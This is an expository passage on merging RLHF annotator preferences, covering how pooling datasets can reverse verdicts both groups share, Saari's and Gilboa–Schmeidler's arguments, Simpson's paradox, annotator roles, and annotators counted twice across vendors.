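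Some reversals would occur even if the groups had identical tastes, because fitted rewards contain noise. To estimate how many, the developer can shuffle the group labels among the comparisons of each pair. Each group then keeps the same number of comparisons on that pair but loses its distinctive opinions. Reversals that remain after shuffling come from noise, uneven coverage or the model's features, and any additional reversals in the original data come from differences between the groups. Repeating the test with every pair weighted equally within each group would show how many reversals better coverage could prevent.

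The same data could show how often the pooled model overrules majorities, but only on pairs that several people from each group have judged. Datasets with one label per comparison can't show this, however large they are.

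## Whether a shared verdict ought to survive merging

A developer who counts such reversals still has to decide whether they are faults. Noothigattu and colleagues doubt that every good method should satisfy separability. They call it "an extremely strong requirement", though they grant that it looks innocuous at first.

### Unanimity among groups

Hardly anyone thinks the collective ranking may put *b* above *a* if every annotator prefers *a* to *b*. Consistency under merging applies the same requirement to groups, as the extended Pareto condition does for lotteries. If two groups reach the same verdict and a developer overturns it after merging them, the developer can't justify the result to either group by saying that it lost to the other.

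But a group that ranks *b* above *a*, unlike a person who does, has usually overruled some of its members, and their preferences are still in the data after a merge. In the example with twenty annotators, Kemeny's rule put *b* above *a* in both groups, although most of the twenty preferred *a*.

A better argument concerns the power to draw the groups. When the twenty annotators form groups of thirteen and seven, Kemeny's rule puts *b* first in both. An organiser who prefers *a* can divide the same people differently:

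| Ranking | Group of eleven | Group of nine |
|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 4 | 3 |
| *bca* | 3 | 2 |
| *cab* | 2 | 2 |
| *bac* | 2 | 2 |

Now *a* beats both rivals by one vote in each group, so it comes first in both. The organiser can truthfully announce that every group chose *b*, or that every group chose *a*, without changing anyone's ranking. This is impossible under a rule that adds scores, because the totals are the same however the organiser divides the people.

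This protection covers only unanimous groups. Suppose five of nine annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and an organiser divides the nine into three groups of three, with three supporters of *a* in one group and one in each of the others. The four supporters of *b* then win two of the three groups. Counting votes between two responses meets every condition on merging, but an organiser who lets the majority of groups decide can still arrange a win for *b*.

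### The same verdict for different reasons

Two populations can prefer the same response while each rejects the other's reason. Suppose response *a* declines to describe a home remedy and response *b* describes it. One population prefers *a* because it thinks the remedy is harmful, though it finds *b* well written. The other thinks the remedy is harmless but finds *b* badly written. If the first population is right about the writing and the second is right about the harm, neither objection to *b* is correct. The comparisons record only that both populations preferred *a*, so a developer would need separate judgements of harm and writing to notice that the populations disagree about both.

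Merging can also require a compromise that neither group would have chosen alone. For the twenty annotators, *abc* was that compromise, since each group's own ranking suited the other group badly. On this view *abc* is a fair bargain, even though it gives up the only thing the two rankings shared, which was putting *b* first. The argument works only if people care about the whole order, because someone who cares only about the top response has no reason to give it up.

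### Is the reversal sensible?

Noothigattu and colleagues defend the reversal in their example, where pooling puts *c* above *a* although both separate models rank *a* higher. In the pooled data, *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *a*, each by 100 to 1, and they think *a*'s 12–8 record against *c* isn't enough to override that. They conclude that the fitted model's behaviour "seems perfectly sensible".

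Whether the chain is a consensus depends on who gave the answers. Suppose both datasets sample one population whose members each rank the three responses. If the recorded shares are right, 99% prefer *c* to *b* and 99% prefer *b* to *a*, so at least 98% must prefer *c* to *a*. The chance that *a* would then win 12 or more of 20 comparisons with *c* is below one in a quadrillion. Such a result is also very unlikely if all annotators instead perceive a single quality imprecisely, because the pooled Bradley–Terry model gives *a* only a 2% chance of beating *c*. The 12–8 record of *a* against *c* therefore refutes the assumption that would make the chain a consensus.

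The datasets almost certainly come from populations that disagree about *b*. In that case, the chain is much weaker than it looks. In the first population, 60% prefer *a* to *c* and 99% prefer *c* to *b*, so at least 59% prefer *a* to *b*. By the same reasoning, at least 59% of the second population prefer *b* to *c*. If the populations are equally large, at most 70% of the union prefer *c* to *b*, and at most 70% prefer *b* to *a*. The pooled data show 99% for both preferences only because nobody asked the first population to compare *a* with *b*, or the second to compare *b* with *c*.

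The defence is stronger when there is little direct evidence. Suppose *a* beats *c* in only two of three comparisons in each dataset, *c* beats *b* by 12 to 8 in the first, and *b* beats *a* by 12 to 8 in the second. Both separate models again rank *a* above *c*, and the pooled model ranks *c* above *a*, this time by 0.25. If that gap is right, *a* would still win at least four of the six comparisons with *c* about 24% of the time. A single shared standard fits all these answers well, and the forty comparisons with *b* are reasonable grounds for overruling the six direct ones.

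Training reverses the verdict in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the reversal alone whether merging has revealed anything. Checking how well the pooled model fits the direct comparisons would distinguish the two cases. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that their counterexamples may identify settings where such models are inappropriate.

### Whether circular preferences cancel

The impossibility proof for majority rules depends on population $P$, six of the nine annotators, in which two people hold each of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. If $P$ is a perfect tie, adding it to $Q$ should not change $Q$'s choice of *b*.

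Saari thinks a shared verdict should survive merging. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) develops a theory that accounts for every conflict between Borda and Condorcet winners among three alternatives, and balanced cycles like $P$ are central to the dispute. Each response in $P$ comes first, second and last equally often. If the 4–2 majority for *a* over *b* counts as support for *a*, then the equal majorities for *b* over *c* and for *c* over *a* must count as equal support for *b* and for *c*. The three majorities together favour no response, so the three rankings should cancel.

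Saari's side also objects that pairwise counts discard the fact that people's preferences are transitive. Six annotators with circular preferences, four in one direction and two in the other, would produce exactly the same counts as $P$. A majority rule therefore treats them the same as the consistent annotators in $P$. An RLHF developer may also be unable to tell the two groups apart, since pooled comparisons often don't show who made which choice.

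Majoritarians reply that without *c*, $P$ would have no cycle, only the 4–2 majority for *a* over *b*. In the union, *c* loses to both *a* and *b*, so the remaining choice is between those two, and cancelling $P$ discards six people's preferences about it.

The underlying disagreement is about what *c* contributes. The four who prefer *a* to *b* rank them next to each other, while the two who prefer *b* to *a* rank *c* in between. The two sides balance only if a gap of two places counts twice as much as a gap of one. That is the Borda count's assumption about strength of preference, and anyone who rejects it need not accept that $P$ is a tie.

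Majoritarian rules also have a problem when the cycle is large. Let $P$ have sixty annotators, twenty with each ranking, and merge it with the three in $Q$, two of whom prefer *b* to *a* and all of whom rank *c* last. In the union, *a* beats *b* by 19, *b* beats *c* by 23 and *c* beats *a* by 17. The maximal lottery gives *a* 39%, *c* 32% and *b* 29%. Each had one third before the merge, so adding three people who mostly favour *b* made *b* the least likely response, behind even *c*, which all three rank last. It is hard to see what information in $P$ could justify that.

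Saari's cancellation argument is more convincing when the responses are fixed for independent reasons, such as when annotators have to rank a short list of policies, than when the developer generates them.

### The combination axiom

Economists have studied the same condition for predictions based on past cases, such as a doctor's judgement of a new patient in the light of earlier ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002), in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, describe a memory $I$ by the number of times $I(c)$ that it contains each case $c$, so that combining two memories means adding their counts. Their *combination axiom*, also central to a paper they published in 2003, requires that

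$$x \succsim_I y \ \text{ and } \ x \succsim_J y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim_{I+J} y,$$

where $x \succsim_I y$ means that $x$ is at least as plausible as $y$ given memory $I$. If either memory makes $x$ strictly more plausible, so must the combination.

They add three further conditions. Every memory must rank all the possibilities, without cycles. Enough repetitions of one memory must outweigh any other. And for any four possibilities, some memory must produce each strict order of them, a condition they call *diversity*. It follows that there are numbers $v(x,c)$, the support that case $c$ gives to $x$, such that

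$$x \succsim_I y \iff \sum_c I(c)\,v(x,c) \ge \sum_c I(c)\,v(y,c).$$

If ballots are treated as cases and responses as possibilities, this is a scoring rule in Myerson's broad sense. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't need neutrality, because their diversity condition excludes the problematic examples. In *Second-order Inductive Inference*, O'Callaghan (2019) proves that diversity among four or more possibilities requires at least four kinds of case. Myerson's counterexample without neutrality had four alternatives but only three kinds of ballot, so it does not satisfy diversity.

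The axiom suits a learner who considers each case separately and adds up the results. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed it, describe a case where it fails in *Simplicity and likelihood* (2010). Someone who favours simple theories may prefer a simple theory on each of two databases, even though a complex one fits both better, but switch to the complex theory when the databases are merged, because its combined advantage in fit now outweighs the simplicity.

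A prior belief has the same effect. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a response is safe, and each of two populations supplies evidence that is four times as likely if the response is unsafe. Either population alone lowers the odds to 9 to 4, so the response is still probably safe. Both together lower them to 9 to 16, so it is probably unsafe. The merged verdict should include the prior only once, even though both separate verdicts relied on it.

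To allow for this, Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the axiom with a weaker one, *recombination*. It says that if one way of dividing a set of observations makes both parts favour *a*, no other way may make both parts favour *b*. The organiser with the twenty annotators exploited exactly this kind of reversal, so the argument about drawing groups supports only recombination. But together with conditions that resemble the earlier ones, the weaker axiom still excludes majority rules, because it leads to a sum of support from each case plus a fixed starting amount for each theory.

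Even recombination fails when observations together support a different conclusion than each does alone. In an example from the same paper, either of two symptoms alone points to a common disease, but both in one patient point to a rare one. Two records of the first symptom favour the common disease, and so do two records of the second. If the same four records are regrouped into two pairs, each with one record of each symptom, both pairs favour the rare disease.

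The exception that matters most for reward models arises when the learner also has to learn which cases are alike. O'Callaghan retells an example from the 2003 paper. In the first database, Mary chose restaurant $x$ over $y$, which suggests that John would too. The second database contains no choice between $x$ and $y$, so it favours neither on its own. Under the axiom, the merged databases should therefore imply that John probably prefers $x$. But in the second database John and Mary repeatedly choose differently, which makes Mary's choice of $x$ a reason to expect John to choose $y$. If the second database also contained one weak hint that John likes $x$, each database would favour $x$ on its own, but the merged databases could still rightly favour $y$.

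O'Callaghan answers that the record of Mary's choice omits something pivotal. Similarly, two drivers who behave differently at the same junction are puzzling only until the record shows that one faced a red light and the other a green one. Adding such details helps when someone knows what to record, but often the relevant difference becomes visible only in the combined data. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, argue that a precedent matters partly because it changes how heavily people weigh other cases. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, show that the best-fitting measure of similarity is unique when there are many observations and few relevant variables.

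Reward models learn their features from the comparisons, so one population's answers can change how the model generalizes from another population's answers to an unseen response. If merging reverses a shared verdict on such a response, the reversal may result from learning. It may also be noise, since a network with hundreds of features is far from the case where only a few variables matter.

Some reversals involve no learning. Suppose a developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. In one dataset *a* wins 9 of 10 and *b* wins 80 of 100, and in another *a* wins 30 of 100 and *b* wins 2 of 10. So *a* leads in both, by 90% to 80% and by 30% to 20%, but trails in the pool by 35% to 75%. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because most of *a*'s comparisons come from the dataset where wins were rare. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss the paradox in university admissions, where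 rates by department and overall rates led to opposite conclusions. They reply that the axiom applies only to observations that bear directly on the question, such as matched pairs of applicants to one department. Direct comparisons of *a* with *b* are observations of that kind, and pooling them can't reverse a majority that both datasets share.

### What the annotators are for

Merging experts' opinions on a fact differs from merging citizens' votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may have, and the case for requiring a shared verdict to survive merging is stronger for some roles than for others.

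In the role Coyne calls *extension*, annotators apply the designers' standard to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. A shared verdict has no authority in this role, because two populations can misread the same instruction in the same way, and the designers may overrule both. A reversal after merging is still useful because it identifies a pair of responses that the designers should judge themselves.

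Annotators can also supply *evidence*. If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, and errors are independent, the likelihoods of the two datasets multiply. Evidence that favours one definite hypothesis over another in both populations then favours it in the union. A reversal can be justified only if both verdicts relied on the same prior. "Response *a* is better than *c*" is less definite because it leaves open the quality of every other response, which is how *b* could affect the result in the example from Noothigattu and colleagues.

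If annotators are evidence of what a community thinks, Coyne recommends using the share who hold each view, since the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion. As with averaged preference models, if the majority in each population prefers the same response in a pair, the majority in the merged population automatically does too. However, a shared ranking of many responses may not survive merging.

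Finally, annotators may have *authority*, a right to help decide because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and suggests this role for politically controversial questions. The appeal to unanimity among groups is strongest here, but only if the groups have standing. Two countries that each choose *a* can reasonably complain if the joint model prefers *b*, but two vendors' batches of workers can't, because vendors don't represent anyone. If authority belongs to the assembly as a whole, each member is entitled to an equal vote but not to have a subgroup's verdict preserved. For such an assembly, Coyne starts with majority rule, which conflicts with reinforcement.

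Where groups do have standing, the condition has a practical advantage. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the weights of stakeholder groups should be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advice. Under a rule that adds scores, reweighting never reverses a verdict the groups share, so they can act on what they agree about and argue over weights only where they differ.

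Halpern and colleagues point out that standard reward training treats all annotators as interchangeable, so it ignores these roles. Instructions often leave the role unclear too. If one vendor asks which response best fits company policy and another asks which response people prefer, both may return *a* even though their annotators answered different questions. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement, which would at least ensure that populations that agree have made the same kind of judgement.

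### Annotators who count twice

All the conditions assume that the populations share no members. Gilboa and Schmeidler state the combination axiom for "two disjoint memories", and *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) restricts a related weighted-average axiom to disjoint sets.

Without this restriction the demand is unreasonable even for two responses. Suppose three annotators who prefer *a* work for both of two vendors, and each vendor also employs two people of its own who prefer *b*. Both vendors report 3 to 2 for *a*. But there are only seven people, and four of them prefer *b*. Pooling the files without checking names gives 6 to 4 for *a*, because it counts three people twice. For any rule that adds scores, the correct total is

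$$S_{P\cup Q}(x) = S_P(x) + S_Q(x) - S_{P\cap Q}(x),$$

and subtracting the last term can reverse an order that both populations share.

The distortion grows with the number of vendors. If ten vendors employ the same three supporters of *a*, and each adds two supporters of *b* of its own, all ten report a majority for *a* although 20 of the 23 people prefer *b*. Someone could manufacture agreement between populations this way, and consistency under merging would then preserve the false result.

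Copied answers cause a similar problem when annotators' answers are treated as evidence. If an annotator is right 70% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, two independent annotators who agree are right 84% of the time. If one copied the other, they are right only 70% of the time. A developer could use names or worker numbers to remove people who appear twice, but not to detect different people who all took their answers from the same chatbot.
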